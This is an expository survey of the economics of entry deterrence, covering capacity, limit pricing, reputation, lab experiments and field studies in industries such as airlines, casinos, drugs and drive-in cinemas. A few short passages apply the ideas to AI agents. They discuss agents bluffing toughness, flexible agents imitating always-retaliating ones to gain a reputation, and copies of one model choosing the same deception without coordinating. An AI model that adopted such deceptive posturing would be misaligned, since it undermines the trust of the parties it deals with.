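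Growing demand can make idle capacity useful for deterring entry even with a straight-line demand curve. Robles took the idea from the American antitrust case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, in which Judge Learned Hand described the company as always ready to "face every newcomer with new capacity". In Robles's model, the market lasts two periods and is larger in the second. An entrant may accept a loss in the first period to gain a foothold, because after entry the incumbent no longer gets to build first. To keep the entrant out, the incumbent needs enough capacity to make entry unprofitable over the two periods combined.

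Suppose the market in Dixit's example is about to double, so that next year's price will be 240 minus total output. If the two firms competed next year without having built capacity in advance, each would produce 70 units. An incumbent that has built fewer than 70 units of capacity therefore does not affect next year's competition, because it would expand to 70 anyway. This year, a monopolist would not produce more than 60 units even if its capacity were already paid for, so any capacity large enough to affect next year's competition must be partly idle now.

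Such idle capacity is credible because the incumbent would use it once the market grew. Whether holding it is worthwhile depends on the entrant's fixed costs and on how much the second period matters. Robles proves that it is sometimes worthwhile when demand is linear. He also finds that an incumbent never holds idle capacity if it expects the entrant to stay out at first and enter later, because it would be paying for a deterrent that would fail.

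Allen and colleagues explain idle capacity differently, by the time it takes to build. In their model, the incumbent builds, the entrant sees this and builds, and then both set prices without being able to expand. When capacity is limited, both firms may vary their prices at random, because a predictable price invites the rival to undercut it. If the incumbent sets the lower price, it sells more than before and runs some of its idle plant. It cuts back only when the entrant undercuts it. The idle plant lowers the profit an entrant can expect, even though the incumbent will not always use it.

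They find this outcome more likely when capacity is cheap and when the incumbent's running costs are lower than the entrant's. When capacity is more expensive, an incumbent that overbuilds is more likely to use all its capacity, as in Dixit's model. If firms could instead expand immediately, price competition between sellers of identical goods would drive the price down to cost. A rival with a fixed cost to recover and no cost advantage would then stay out, so the incumbent would not need extra capacity.

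Uncertain demand can also leave idle some of the capacity built to deter entry, though it makes deterrence less attractive. *Uncertainty and entry deterrence* (Maskin, 1999) considers firms that must build before they know how strong demand will be. The incumbent runs its whole plant when demand is strong but cuts back when demand is weak, which keeps the price up for the entrant too. The entrant therefore gains more from strong demand than it loses from weak demand.

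In the example, an entrant with a fixed cost of 484 would stay out if the incumbent had 46 units. Now suppose the 120 in the price formula is equally likely to turn out to be 100 or 140. If the entrant builds 22 units, the incumbent will use only 39 of its 46 when demand is weak. The price will be 39 when demand is weak and 72 when it is strong, for an average of 55.50, compared with 52 without uncertainty. The entrant now makes an average profit of 77 after its fixed cost. To keep it out, the incumbent needs about 54 units, of which it will run only 50 when demand is weak, and its average profit from deterrence falls from 2,024 to about 1,955. Maskin shows that uncertainty can therefore lead an incumbent to let in an entrant it would otherwise have kept out.

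### Several incumbents

When there are several incumbents, keeping an entrant out benefits all of them, including any that contributed nothing, so each may hope that the others will pay. Suppose a lobbying campaign costing 150 would block an entrant that would reduce each of two incumbents' profits by 100. Neither would pay for the campaign alone. In one equilibrium, each expects the other to pay half, so both pay 75 and are better off by 25. In another, each expects the other to pay nothing, so neither pays and the entrant comes in.

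Gilbert and Vives (1986), in *Entry Deterrence and the Free Rider Problem*, found that incumbents do not free-ride on one another when they deter entry by producing more of an identical good. They may even deter too much. In their model, each incumbent commits to an output, and the entrant then stays out if the total is high enough. Kovenock, in *Free riding in noncooperative entry deterrence with differentiated products*, explains why no incumbent leaves this output to the others. Unlike money spent on lobbying, output brings in revenue. The price depends only on the total, so every unit earns the same margin whichever firm sells it, and each incumbent wants to sell as many of those units as possible.

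The overproduction can be severe. Suppose two incumbents face the demand and costs of the earlier example, and the entrant's fixed cost is only 16. The incumbents must produce 82 in total to keep it out. If each produces 41, the price is 38, and each earns 8 per unit, or 328. If each instead produced 30 and let the entrant in, the entrant would add 15 units, the price would be 45, and each incumbent would earn 450. But if only one incumbent cuts back, the entrant comes in while the other incumbent still produces 41, and the one that cut back earns at most about 300. So both may stay at 41, even though each would earn more if both cut back to 30 and let the entrant in.

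This result weakens when the incumbents' products differ. A firm that produces more to deter entry then mainly lowers the price of its own product, so it may prefer that the others produce more instead. Kovenock shows that if the products differ enough, the incumbents can let an entrant in even though they would all be better off in another equilibrium that keeps it out. With moderate differences, they may still overproduce. An earlier dissertation, *Capacity, entry deterrence, and horizontal merger* (1989), found that incumbents with sunk capacity can fail to coordinate in the same way when they sell an identical good.

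Earlier work played down this problem partly by assumption. Kovenock notes that when the economist Douglas Bernheim found equilibria both with and without deterrence in 1984, he concentrated on the one with deterrence, arguing that informal communication would lead firms to it. That is a reasonable guess for a few firms whose managers know one another, but it is less safe for parties that cannot talk or have no reason to believe what they hear.

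Uncertainty about how much spending will deter entry gives each incumbent another reason to spend less. If the incumbents know the amount needed, a firm that withholds its share may let the entrant in. If they don't, extra spending only makes entry somewhat less likely, so each firm stops when spending more would no longer pay for itself, ignoring what it would save the others. Waldman (1987), in *Noncooperative Entry Deterrence, Uncertainty, and the Free Rider Problem*, found that incumbents can spend too little under such uncertainty, but only with certain kinds of investment. Kovenock reports that adding this uncertainty to Gilbert and Vives's model did not change its conclusion.

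A merger removes each firm's temptation to leave the work of keeping rivals out to the other. *Entry Deterrence, Concentration, and Merger Policy* (Das Varma and De Stefano, 2022) gives the example of the merger that the American cable companies Comcast and Time Warner Cable proposed in 2014 and later abandoned. The two served different areas and so hardly competed for subscribers, but both were losing viewers to streaming services such as Netflix. Both stood to gain if regulators let them slow these rivals' video traffic, and a merged company would probably have lobbied harder for this than the two did separately.

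Merging firms that do compete with each other also have more profit to protect afterwards, which gives them a further reason to spend on deterrence. But such a merger also raises prices, which attracts newcomers, so the number of firms that try to enter could rise or fall. Das Varma and De Stefano show that it can fall, and they criticise regulators for considering only the attraction of higher prices when predicting entry.

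## Limit pricing: keeping prices low to discourage entry

Limit pricing means charging less than the monopoly price before anyone has entered, in order to discourage entry. Economists treated low prices as a barrier to entry for decades, even though an incumbent, which can't easily undo building a factory, can raise its price the day after a rival enters. Later theorists found that limit pricing might work because of what rivals can learn from the price, even though it doesn't bind the incumbent.

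### The older account and its flaw

Joe Bain and Paolo Sylos-Labini developed the older account in the 1940s and 1950s, and Franco Modigliani put it into a simple model in 1958. In that model the entrant expects the incumbent to keep producing the same amount after entry.

Suppose again that the price is 120 minus total output. Each firm pays 30 for every unit it makes, with nothing sunk in advance, and the entrant also has a fixed cost of 100. As before, a monopolist would charge 75 and earn 2,025 a year. If it made 70 units and charged 50, it would earn 1,400. An entrant that expected those 70 units to stay on the market would do best to make 10 units. The price would fall to 40, and the entrant would earn 10 on each unit, which only covers its fixed cost. It stays out, and the incumbent earns 1,400 instead of the 900 it would get by sharing the market.

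The low price fails to deter entry for the same reason as Spence's idle factory. Once a rival arrived, the incumbent would cut output from 70 units to 30, and the entrant would earn 800 after its fixed cost, so it enters whatever the earlier price was. The incumbent has then given up 625 in the first year without preventing entry, and would have done better to charge 75 until the rival came. Roberts and Milgrom (1982), in *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information*, accept this conclusion for a rational entrant that knows everything relevant about the incumbent.

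### When a low price reveals low costs

They then dropped the assumption that the entrant knows everything. If only the incumbent knows its own costs, a low price can be a signal, an action from which others infer something they cannot observe.

An example with two kinds of incumbent shows how this works. A high-cost incumbent pays 30 a unit and a low-cost one pays nothing. The entrant pays 30 a unit and now has a fixed cost of 600. In the first year the incumbent is alone and sets a price. The entrant sees the price but not the incumbent's costs, and decides whether to enter for the second year. If it enters, it learns the incumbent's costs and the two firms choose their outputs at the same time.

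| | High-cost incumbent | Low-cost incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Best price when alone | 75 | 60 |
| Yearly profit when alone | 2,025 | 3,600 |
| Yearly profit after entry | 900 | 2,500 |
| Entrant's profit after its fixed cost | 300 | −200 |

If the entrant could see the firm's costs, it would enter against a high-cost firm and stay out against a low-cost one. When it can't see them, a high-cost firm has an incentive to charge 60 so that it looks like a low-cost firm. It gives up 225 in the first year but gains 1,125 in the second if the entrant stays out, so a price of 60 doesn't prove that the firm's costs are low.

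The low-cost firm can prove its costs by charging a price that the other would not copy. At a first-year price of *p*, the high-cost firm earns (*p* − 30) × (120 − *p*). If it copies and keeps the entrant out, it adds 2,025 in the second year. If it charges 75 and accepts entry, it earns 2,025 and then 900. So it copies only when

(*p* − 30) × (120 − *p*) > 900.

The left side is 936 at a price of 42 and 869 at 41, so if prices are whole numbers, the low-cost firm has to charge 41. It earns 3,239 that year, 361 less than the most it could earn, but entry would have cost it 1,100.

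This is a separating equilibrium: the two kinds of firm charge different prices, so the entrant can tell them apart. The high-cost firm charges 75, since the entrant will recognise it anyway. Entry happens exactly as often as it would if costs were public. The low-cost firm gives up 361 in profit only to avoid being mistaken for a high-cost firm, and its customers get a lower price.

In a pooling equilibrium, both kinds of firm charge the same price. Suppose the entrant initially believes there is a one-in-four chance that the firm's costs are high. If both kinds charge 60, the entrant learns nothing from the price and would lose 75 on average by entering, so it stays out. The high-cost firm earns 3,825 over the two years instead of 2,925, and the low-cost firm charges its preferred price. Neither gains by changing its price, provided the entrant would take a higher price as a sign of high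 costs. One time in four, pooling prevents entry that would have happened if costs were public.

Both equilibria are possible at these odds. If the chance that the incumbent has high costs exceeds 40%, pooling can no longer keep the entrant out, because entering without knowing the incumbent's costs would be profitable on average.

Roberts and Milgrom found that private information can even make entry more frequent. If the two kinds of incumbent are equally likely, the example has a third equilibrium. The low-cost firm charges 60, the high-cost firm charges 60 two times in three and 75 otherwise, and an entrant that sees 60 enters four times in five. Entry then happens about 83% of the time, compared with 50% if costs were public, because the entrant often enters against a low-cost firm that it should have avoided. This equilibrium holds only while entrants overlook that no high-cost firm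 would gain by charging 41. Once they notice, the low-cost firm can keep them out by cutting its price to 41.

### Binding oneself and revealing what one is

The firm that charges 41 has not committed itself to anything, and in the second year it raises its price to 60. Its low price changed what the entrant believed about the firm's existing costs, whereas Schelling's house buyer changed his own incentives. One way to tell this kind of signal from a commitment is to ask whether the action would still matter to a rival that already knew everything about the agent. The buyer's bet and Dixit's sunk capacity would still matter, but the low price would not.

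By this test, most early shows of toughness by an AI agent would be signals rather than commitments. An agent that opens a negotiation by rejecting a reasonable offer, or retaliates for a trivial slight, still has all its later options. Its rivals have to judge whether a softer agent could do the same without losing too much. A soft agent would lose little by rejecting one offer, so a single rejection is weak evidence of toughness. Walking away from many profitable deals would be better evidence, if a soft agent would lose more by doing so than it could hope to gain. The agent would bind itself only if it also gave something up, for instance by posting a bond that it loses if it yields.

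A show of toughness deceives nobody when soft agents would lose too much by copying it, as with the price of 41. If rivals can read an agent's code and instructions well enough to know how it will behave, the agent has nothing left to signal and no reason to put on a show. Even in the pooling equilibrium, the entrant knows the odds of facing a high-cost firm and is right on average, so it is not exactly fooled, though it would act differently if it could recognise such a firm.

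Deception is also harder when several parties hold the same secret. *Oligopoly Limit Pricing* (Bagwell and Ramey, 1991) considers several incumbents that all know the industry's costs and an entrant that sees each one's price. The incumbents cannot coordinate a deception, and in the resulting separating equilibrium they do not distort their prices. AI agents that share information but act separately might be in a similar position, although copies of one model could perhaps choose the same deception without coordinating. Whether a high or low price discourages entry also depends on what the secret is. In the experiments in *Oligopoly limit-pricing in the lab* (Müller, Spiegel and Yehezkel, 2009), high costs would affect the entrant too, so a high price might discourage it.

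In a commitment race, an agent that has only signalled, without binding itself, can still back down if it learns that its rival is bound. Two agents that both only signal therefore need not clash, though they may waste a lot of resources on signalling.

### Limit pricing in the laboratory

*Signalling and Adaptive Learning in an Entry Limit Pricing Game* (Cooper, Garvin and Kagel, 1997) tested the signalling model on people. A computer gave each player in the incumbent's role high or low costs with equal probability, and the player chose an output from 1 to 7, where a higher output meant a lower price. Another player saw the output but not the costs, and chose whether to enter. Leaving aside the effect on entry, the best output was 2 for a high-cost player and 4 for a low-cost player. Outputs 6 and 7 were never worthwhile for a high-cost player, even if they kept the entrant out.

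Cooper and Kagel (2001), in *The Impact of Meaningful Context on Strategic Play in Signaling Games*, describe these sessions in detail and add new ones. Each session had 12 to 16 participants, who usually played 36 games and swapped roles every six. In one version, an entrant who learned nothing about costs expected 187 from entering and 250 from staying out, so pooling could keep it out. In the other, such an entrant expected 350 from entering, so pooling could not deter entry and low-cost players had to separate.

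Players reached the predicted outcomes more slowly than the theory describes, starting from the outputs that were best if they ignored entry. In the version that allowed pooling, entrants came in 55% of the time after outputs of 1 or 2 during the first twelve games, but only 16% after 3 or 4. High-cost players noticed, and the share of them choosing more than 2 rose from 29% in the first twelve games to 57% in the last twelve. These sessions used neutral wording ("A players" and "B players"). When the instructions described firms and markets, 47% of high-cost choices were already above 2 in the first twelve games, but the difference had almost disappeared by the end.

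Separation took longer to emerge. In the version that ruled out pooling, low-cost players chose outputs above 4 in only 27% of cases in the last twelve games. When the experimenters brought people back for a second session, the figure reached 85% by the end. Almost all of those choices were output 6, the least costly one that a high-cost player would never copy.

Separation also depended on whether entrants could easily see what a high-cost player would never do. In *Adaptive Learning vs. Equilibrium Refinements in an Entry Limit Pricing Game*, also from 1997, the same three economists replaced the high-cost player's losses at outputs 6 and 7 with small gains. Those outputs were still worse than 2 whatever the entrant did, so the predicted equilibria stayed the same. Yet low-cost players chose more than 4 in only 12% of cases by the end of a first session. Experienced players did so in 32%,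 and none chose 6 in the last twelve games. *Learning in Entry Limit Pricing Games* (2008) found that the data best fit a model in which people learn from experience and only some of them recognise moves that are never worthwhile. An agent can therefore give up profit to send an honest signal and gain nothing, if its rivals don't work out what the signal rules out.

Incumbents may not need to lower prices before entry. In experiments by Edlin, Roux and colleagues (*Hunting Unicorns*, 2019), the threat of price cuts after entry discouraged entrants while incumbents kept charging monopoly prices. It isn't obvious why entrants would believe that threat, since price cuts hurt the incumbent too.

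### A reputation for fighting

One explanation is that an incumbent with many markets fights in one to scare off entrants in the others. *The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) showed that this is surprisingly hard to justify. In the version in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), a chain store faces a different possible entrant in each town, one after another, and each entrant sees what happened before. In a simple numerical example, an entrant gets 0 for staying out, ½ for entering unopposed and −½ if the chain fights. The chain gets 2 if the entrant stays out, 0 if it shares the town and −1 if it fights.

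In the last town, the chain has no later entrants to deter, so it shares the market, and the entrant comes in. Fighting in the second-to-last town cannot change that, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so every entrant comes in and the chain never fights, however many towns there are. Even an entrant that had watched the chain fight every earlier entrant would expect it to share. Selten thought it more plausible that the chain would fight early on and share only near the end.

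Kreps and Wilson showed that this intuition holds if entrants are slightly unsure of the chain's preferences. Suppose entrants think there is a 10% chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to sharing. A weak chain can then fight to look strong. An entrant comes in only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most one half, so each time the chain fights an entrant, later entrants must at least double their estimate that the chain is strong. After three doublings the estimate would be 80%, and nobody would risk entering. A few early fights would therefore protect a weak chain in all the remaining towns. This makes fighting worthwhile, so early entrants who understand it stay away.

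With twenty towns, the first seventeen entrants stay out. The eighteenth enters, because by then a weak chain has so little left to protect that the overall chance of a fight is only 40%. If the chain shares that town, the last two entrants know that it is weak and enter too. With a longer series of towns, a much smaller chance that the chain is strong, such as one in a thousand, is enough to keep entrants out while more than ten towns remain.

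Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, found the same pattern with a different kind of uncertainty. Their incumbent always loses by fighting in any single market, but entrants see a small chance that it is following a fixed rule, such as always fighting. Selten's argument requires common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the facts, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. The argument fails in both papers because this condition doesn't hold. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that a reputation can deter entry even if every entrant knows that the chain is weak, so long as each is unsure whether the others know it.

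A reputation works partly by revealing information and partly by binding the chain. The first fight leaves all the chain's options open, but if it gives in later, it loses the deterrent in every remaining town. That loss serves the same purpose as the fine in the three-step game, and it is smaller when fewer towns remain or the chain cares less about the future. With these payoffs, a weak chain that values each coming town at less than a third of the present one gives in at the first challenge.

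Rivals can easily have a small doubt about whether an AI agent will always retaliate, because a developer could build one that does. If rivals believed that a few such agents existed but could not tell which ones they were, flexible agents would have a reason to imitate them, as long as each kept an identity that others could recognise.

Matters get worse when both sides have a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson also model a single entrant that challenges the incumbent repeatedly, with neither sure whether the other is strong. The result resembles Chicken played over many rounds, and the fighting begins even though neither side has committed itself to anything. A weak side usually holds out at a loss for one more round, hoping the other will give in first. It eventually gives in, but two strong sides fight to the end.

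*On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (Jung, Kagel and Levin, 1994) reports an experiment with the chain-store game in which one incumbent faced eight entrants in turn. Weak incumbents, who would have earned more in any single period by sharing the market, often fought all entrants in the early periods. They did so even when the game included no strong incumbents, so players may have brought their own doubts about whether an incumbent was weak. The results contradicted several of Kreps and Wilson's more detailed predictions. Bruttel and Glöckner object that the experiment simplified players' choices too much to be a good guide to real markets. They also describe a classroom experiment with more realistic pricing, in which incumbents only sometimes achieved a monopoly.

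People also challenge a player with a reputation more often than the theory predicts when they expect to face that player again. In Kreps and Wilson's basic model, it makes no difference whether the incumbent faces many entrants once each or one entrant many times. *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building*, a laboratory study of chain-store and buyer-seller games, found that long-run opponents challenged the player with a reputation significantly more often than short-run opponents did. That player's past behaviour predicted its future behaviour better than the equilibrium allows, so a challenge yielded useful information that a long-run opponent could itself use in later rounds.

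## Do firms commit early to deter entry? The evidence

In theory, an incumbent can sometimes keep rivals out by building early or pricing low, and people playing entry games in a laboratory learn to do something similar. Economists have looked for this behaviour in real industries, from aluminium to drive-in cinemas. They have found incumbents that cut prices when threatened with entry and firms that entered markets early to keep others out, but few of the idle factories that Spence described.

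### Why deterrence is hard to detect

When nobody enters a market, it is hard to tell whether the incumbent deterred rivals or the market never attracted any. Gil, Houde and colleagues (2024) explain in *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* that this difficulty arises because firms invest in response to a threat that researchers cannot see. Researchers also rarely know a firm's costs and profits, which they would need to estimate what it would have built if it had expected no rivals.

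An incumbent's spare capacity is easier to see than its reasons for having it. *Entry Deterring Capacity in the Texas Lodging Industry* (Conlin and Kadiyali, 2004) lists several reasons unrelated to entry. A firm may expect demand to grow, and many plants can only be built large. Demand may have been higher in the past, or it may vary with the season. Firms that collude to restrict output will also leave some capacity unused. Suppose the only producer in a growing market runs its plant at 80% and no newcomer appears. The spare capacity could have deterred entry, or the firm could simply have built it because it expected sales to rise.

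According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, a researcher has to establish whether the incentive to deter entry is large enough to matter and, separately, whether firms recognise it and act on it. Showing that spare capacity keeps entrants away answers only the first question, because the incumbent may have had the capacity for some other reason.

Looking for idle capacity can also miss the deterrence that is most credible in theory. In the earlier example of Dixit's model, the incumbent built 48 units instead of 45 to keep a rival out and used them all, so a survey of idle plants would not detect the deterrence. Failing to find idle capacity is therefore much stronger evidence against Spence's account than against Dixit's.

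### Capacity in aluminium, chemicals, hotels and casinos

In 1945, long before economists modelled expansion as a way to deter entry, a US federal appeals court held that Alcoa had illegally monopolised the market for aluminium ingot. Judge Learned Hand, whose description of the company later gave Robles his idea, counted it against Alcoa that it had kept expanding before anyone else could enter. But demand for aluminium was rising, and a sole producer that foresaw this would have expanded anyway. The court did not estimate how much Alcoa would have built without the prospect of rivals, so its judgment is weak evidence that Alcoa built more than rising demand alone would explain.

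DuPont's expansion in titanium dioxide, a white pigment, raised the same difficulty. In the early 1970s DuPont had about 40% of the North American market and began building a plant twice the normal size. Ghemawat concluded in a 1984 case study, as Conlin and Kadiyali summarise it, that DuPont, the lowest-cost producer, preempted its competitors' expansion by adding capacity. The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, brought a case against DuPont but dismissed it in 1980, finding that the company's lower costs and demand forecasts could justify the expansion. The case shows that a firm with a cost advantage can build in time to hold competitors back. Economists studied DuPont because it looked like an example of preemption, so the case is not evidence of how often firms do this.

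Lieberman (1987), in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, examined 38 chemical products, which gives a better idea of how common the practice is. He used statistical models of when incumbents and newcomers invested, and studied particular cases in detail. If incumbents were building to keep others out, we would expect them to invest differently from newcomers, who have no position to defend. But the two groups generally invested in similar ways, and incumbents rarely built excess capacity in advance to deter entry. This is strong evidence against routine overbuilding in chemicals, though the study could easily have missed small amounts of extra capacity that a firm then used, as in Dixit's model.

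Spare capacity may discourage entrants even if firms didn't build it for that purpose. Masson and Shaanan, as described by Conlin and Kadiyali, studied 26 American industries and found less entry where incumbents had more idle capacity and lower profit margins. Masson and Shaanan did not find more idle capacity in industries with fewer firms, and concluded that there was no evidence of firms adding it strategically. Mathis and Koscianski concluded that idle capacity had reduced entry into the American titanium metal industry between 1962 and 1991. Hilke found only a weak relationship between idle capacity and entry in 16 manufacturing industries, using imports as a stand-in for entry. Capacity left idle by a recession could produce all these results.

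To get closer to firms' motives, Conlin and Kadiyali asked which firms hold the idle capacity. A firm with a large market share has more to lose from a newcomer, and if it has few rivals, it cannot rely on them to deter entry. So if hotels keep spare rooms partly to deter entry, markets with few owners should have more empty rooms, and large owners should have more of them than small ones. Conlin and Kadiyali tested this on 3,830 Texas hotels from 1991 to 1997. Hotels suit this test because their capacity is the number of rooms, and an owner cannot move rooms to another town as an airline can move its planes.

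Conlin and Kadiyali found both patterns, but the effects were small. When they treated each county as a market, the share of rooms that were idle was about one percentage point higher with two equal owners than with four, in an industry where about 42% of rooms were empty on average. Within the same county and year, if one owner's share of the market's rooms was ten percentage points larger than another's, the share of its own rooms that were idle was 1.15 points higher. In the raw figures, larger owners had a smaller share of their rooms empty. The relationship reversed only once they allowed for differences between brands and for newly opened hotels. Conlin and Kadiyali think deterrence is the most likely explanation but say they cannot exclude others, such as large owners expecting faster growth.

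If hotels in Texas built spare rooms to keep rivals out, the strategy had limited success. New entrants owned most of the hotels that opened in these years. Wilson (2010), in *Branding and Spatial Preemption*, found that the state's large lodging companies did not deter entry by competitors. Wilson attributes this to many travellers preferring a particular brand, so a rival chain can still find customers in a town where an incumbent has already built.

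Casinos provide better evidence, because researchers can observe plans to open new ones. Cookson (2018), in *Anticipated Entry and Entry Deterrence*, collected such plans across the American industry and found that incumbents enlarged their casinos when a planned casino nearby was uncertain to open, but not when its entry was assured. A firm that was only preparing for tougher competition would have reason to expand in both cases, so the difference suggests that incumbents were trying to prevent entry.

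The average expansion, 2,300 square feet, was associated with a 6.8-percentage-point higher chance that the planned casino would fail to open. Part of that association could exist because incumbents chose to expand against plans that were already weak. Cookson concludes that deterrence is viable especially when newcomers face other serious barriers. This fits Dixit's model, in which the incumbent could keep out only entrants with high fixed costs.

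### Airlines under threat from Southwest

The expansion of Southwest Airlines, a low-cost carrier, let economists see when incumbents on a route faced a threat of entry. In October 2006 it began flying from Washington Dulles to several cities, including Chicago. It already served Cleveland but did not yet fly between Cleveland and Dulles. Airlines on that route could see that Southwest now had staff and gates at both ends.

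Goolsbee and Syverson (2005), in *How do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, studied 704 routes that came under threat in this way between 1993 and 2004. Once Southwest was operating at both airports, it had an 18.5% chance of starting the route in any given quarter, about 70 times higher than if it served only one. They compared seven major airlines' fares on these routes with the same airlines' fares two to three years earlier.

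Fares had fallen by 17% by the time Southwest was present at both ends of a route, by 21% when it began flying the route, and eventually by 29%. Over half of the total fall therefore came before there was any new competition. Falling costs at the airports explain little of this, because the early fall was still 15% when Goolsbee and Syverson allowed for fares on the airlines' other routes from the same airports. Fares also did not fall on routes to neighbouring airports that Southwest was not threatening, such as Chicago O'Hare when it threatened a route to Chicago Midway.

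They found no clear increase in the number of flights or seats before entry. Planes became fuller instead, which is the opposite of building idle capacity. *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats*, a later study of the same question, reached a different result with data that run to 2022:

| | Goolsbee and Syverson | *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats* (2025) |
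|---|---|---|
| Years | 1993–2004 | 1999–2022 |
| Fares before entry | 17% lower | 6–8% lower |
| Fares after entry | 21–29% lower | 16–18% lower |
| Capacity before entry | No clear change | 10–40% higher |

In the later study, the extra capacity appeared up to six quarters before the threat was established. Either airlines changed their approach or the earlier study had too little capacity data to detect the increase. Goolsbee and Syverson had capacity figures for only about a sixth of their observations, mostly on the busiest routes. Airlines can also move planes to another route if Southwest enters anyway, so adding flights commits them less than building a factory commits a manufacturer.

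Early fare cuts are puzzling for the same reason as limit pricing, since an airline can reverse them as soon as Southwest enters. Goolsbee and Syverson looked for a motive by examining 223 routes that Southwest began flying as soon as it arrived at the second airport. Southwest had announced these routes in advance, so incumbents had almost no hope of keeping it out. Fares on these routes did not fall significantly before it entered. This suggests the cuts on other routes were meant to deter entry, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out equally large cuts on the announced routes.

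They also suggest that airlines might have cut fares to build loyalty among valuable customers before Southwest arrived. In an earlier draft, they had found smaller cuts on leisure routes, where fewer passengers belong to frequent-flyer programmes. Loyal customers could discourage Southwest from entering, but would also be worth having if it entered anyway.

*A model of dynamic limit pricing* (Sweeting, Roberts and Gedge, 2020) explains the cuts as signals. It extends Roberts and Milgrom's model so that the incumbent repeatedly signals information relevant to how profitable entry would be, and this repetition can lead to much larger price cuts. When fitted to the airline industry, the extended model predicted a pattern of price changes across markets similar to the one in the data. Signalling is therefore a workable explanation, though this result does not rule out loyalty. Under either explanation,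 the airlines could still change their fares, so the cuts are evidence that firms act early against rivals but not that they commit themselves.

### Markets where deterrence could tip the balance

Ellison and Ellison (2011) devised a test that does not require knowing what each firm would have done without a rival. In a very small market, no newcomer would enter anyway, so the incumbent has no reason to spend money on deterrence. In a very large market, newcomers will enter whatever the incumbent does. Spending on deterrence should therefore be most useful in mid-sized markets.

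In their model the incumbent does not know the entrant's fixed cost when it invests. Its extra incentive to deter entry is the product of

- the profit it would lose if the rival entered,
- the amount by which a little more investment reduces the rival's profit, and
- the likelihood that the rival is so close to breaking even that this would change its decision.

The last of these is close to zero in very small and very large markets. If the incumbent's investment would otherwise rise or fall steadily with market size, a bump or dip in the middle is a sign of deterrence.

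They applied the test to 63 drugs that lost patent protection in the United States between 1986 and 1992, after which other firms could sell cheaper generic copies. The blockbuster Prozac faced 21 generic competitors within 18 months of losing its protection and lost over 80% of its market. Less successful drugs often faced no generic competitors.

A drug maker can deter generic entry by no longer promoting its drug before the patent expires. A sales representative who persuades a doctor to prescribe the drug also helps the makers of generic copies, because pharmacists can often supply a copy instead. Stopping promotion therefore makes the market less attractive to enter. Ellison and Ellison call this "playing dead". The table groups the drugs by annual revenue and shows the cost of sales visits to doctors, using Ellison and Ellison's assumption of $10 a minute.

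| Drugs grouped by revenue | Average yearly revenue | Share facing generic entry within three years | Sales visits as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $0.9 million | 0% | 5.1% |
| Second | $7.6 million | 43% | 1.3% |
| Third | $22.2 million | 86% | 5.5% |
| Fourth | $52.3 million | 80% | 8.4% |
| Highest | $127.4 million | 92% | 4.2% |

Spending is lowest in the second group, the only one where entry was really in doubt. But each group has only 10 to 14 drugs, and a few heavy advertisers affect the averages. The dip was significant at the 5% level in one statistical test but not in another. Advertising in medical journals showed a similar but weaker dip. The range of doses and forms in which firms sold each drug, another possible way to make entry harder, showed no sign of deterrence. Nor did changes in drug prices in the year before expiry. Ellison and Ellison judged their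 evidence "not very strong".

Gil and colleagues applied the same idea to the timing of entry by American drive-in cinemas between 1945 and 1957. Equipment was getting cheaper and better, so a firm without potential rivals would often have waited. Suppose a cinema costs 100 to build this year and 80 next year, leaving aside this year's ticket sales. In a mid-sized town, one cinema would earn 150 over its life and two would earn 60 each. A firm that builds now makes a profit of 50, because a rival that sees the cinema will not pay 80 next year to earn 60. If the firm waits, it might make 70, but its rival might build first. In a larger town, where two cinemas would earn 130 each, the rival will build anyway, so the firm gains nothing by paying 20 extra to build early.

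Gil and colleagues measured market size mainly by the share of warm days in a year, because bad weather closed drive-ins. Among the 1,996 counties that got a drive-in during these years, those with about 47% warm days were the most likely to get one early, before 1950. Both colder and hotter counties were less likely to. The number of drive-ins at the end of the period kept rising with the share of warm days, so the lower rate of early opening in hotter counties can't be explained by their being worse places for a drive-in.

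They then used a model of the industry to estimate the effects of this rush. According to Compass Lexecon's 2026 notice of the published paper, the wish to preempt rivals raised early entry by up to 40% in mid-sized markets. It also raised entry costs by 5% and reduced firms' expected value by 1%. In the 2024 version, they found that the long-run number of cinemas was unchanged, so firms paid more to reach the same number sooner.

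Gil and colleagues compared the market with a hypothetical one in which each firm sets its entry plan at the start and keeps to it whatever its rivals do. Opening early then deters no one, so firms have no reason to hurry. The race therefore depended on followers being willing to give way, as does Kokotajlo's argument about AI agents. Of the field evidence, these cinemas come closest to a commitment race, because each was a sunk investment on a particular piece of land. Firms did race to open them, but the race cost fairly little.

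### Why firms seldom overbuild

Part of the explanation is that overbuilding is profitable only in a narrow range of markets. In the example of Dixit's model, the entrant's fixed cost had to be between 400 and 506.25. A sample of 38 chemical products might contain few firms in that range, so Lieberman's finding does not mean that such firms fail to overbuild. The casino and cinema studies found deterrence by examining markets where it could affect entry.

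Uncertain demand gives firms another reason to hold back. A firm can lose money on capacity that is hard to reverse if demand is lower than expected. Maskin showed that uncertainty also raises the capacity needed to keep an entrant out. Ruble (2016) shows how a first mover can reduce the conflict between commitment and flexibility by splitting its investment into an early instalment that establishes its position and a later one that depends on how the market develops. Researchers looking for a single large, early investment would also miss this strategy. These results are theoretical, however, and none of the field studies measures how much less firms overbuild because of uncertainty.

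Firms also have cheaper ways to discourage rivals. An airline can cut fares for a few months and raise them again, and a drug maker saves money by advertising less. In a survey Smiley published in 1988, American managers reported using advertising and a wide range of products against entrants more often than low prices or excess capacity. Managers can report motives that market data do not reveal, but they may not know why their firm built a plant, and those who do know have legal reasons not to say it was meant to exclude rivals.

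An incumbent may not need to do anything to deter entry. *Forward induction and the excess capacity puzzle*, an experiment from Universitat Pompeu Fabra, used a game inspired by the model described earlier in which a large entrant drives the incumbent out. In the experiment, however, incumbents tended to keep the market. The players seemed to think that moving first gave the incumbent an advantage even if it had committed no capacity, and they kept this belief as they gained experience. If real entrants think the same way, building extra capacity would be a waste. But real entrants have more reason than laboratory players to examine an incumbent's costs, and many did enter the markets described here.

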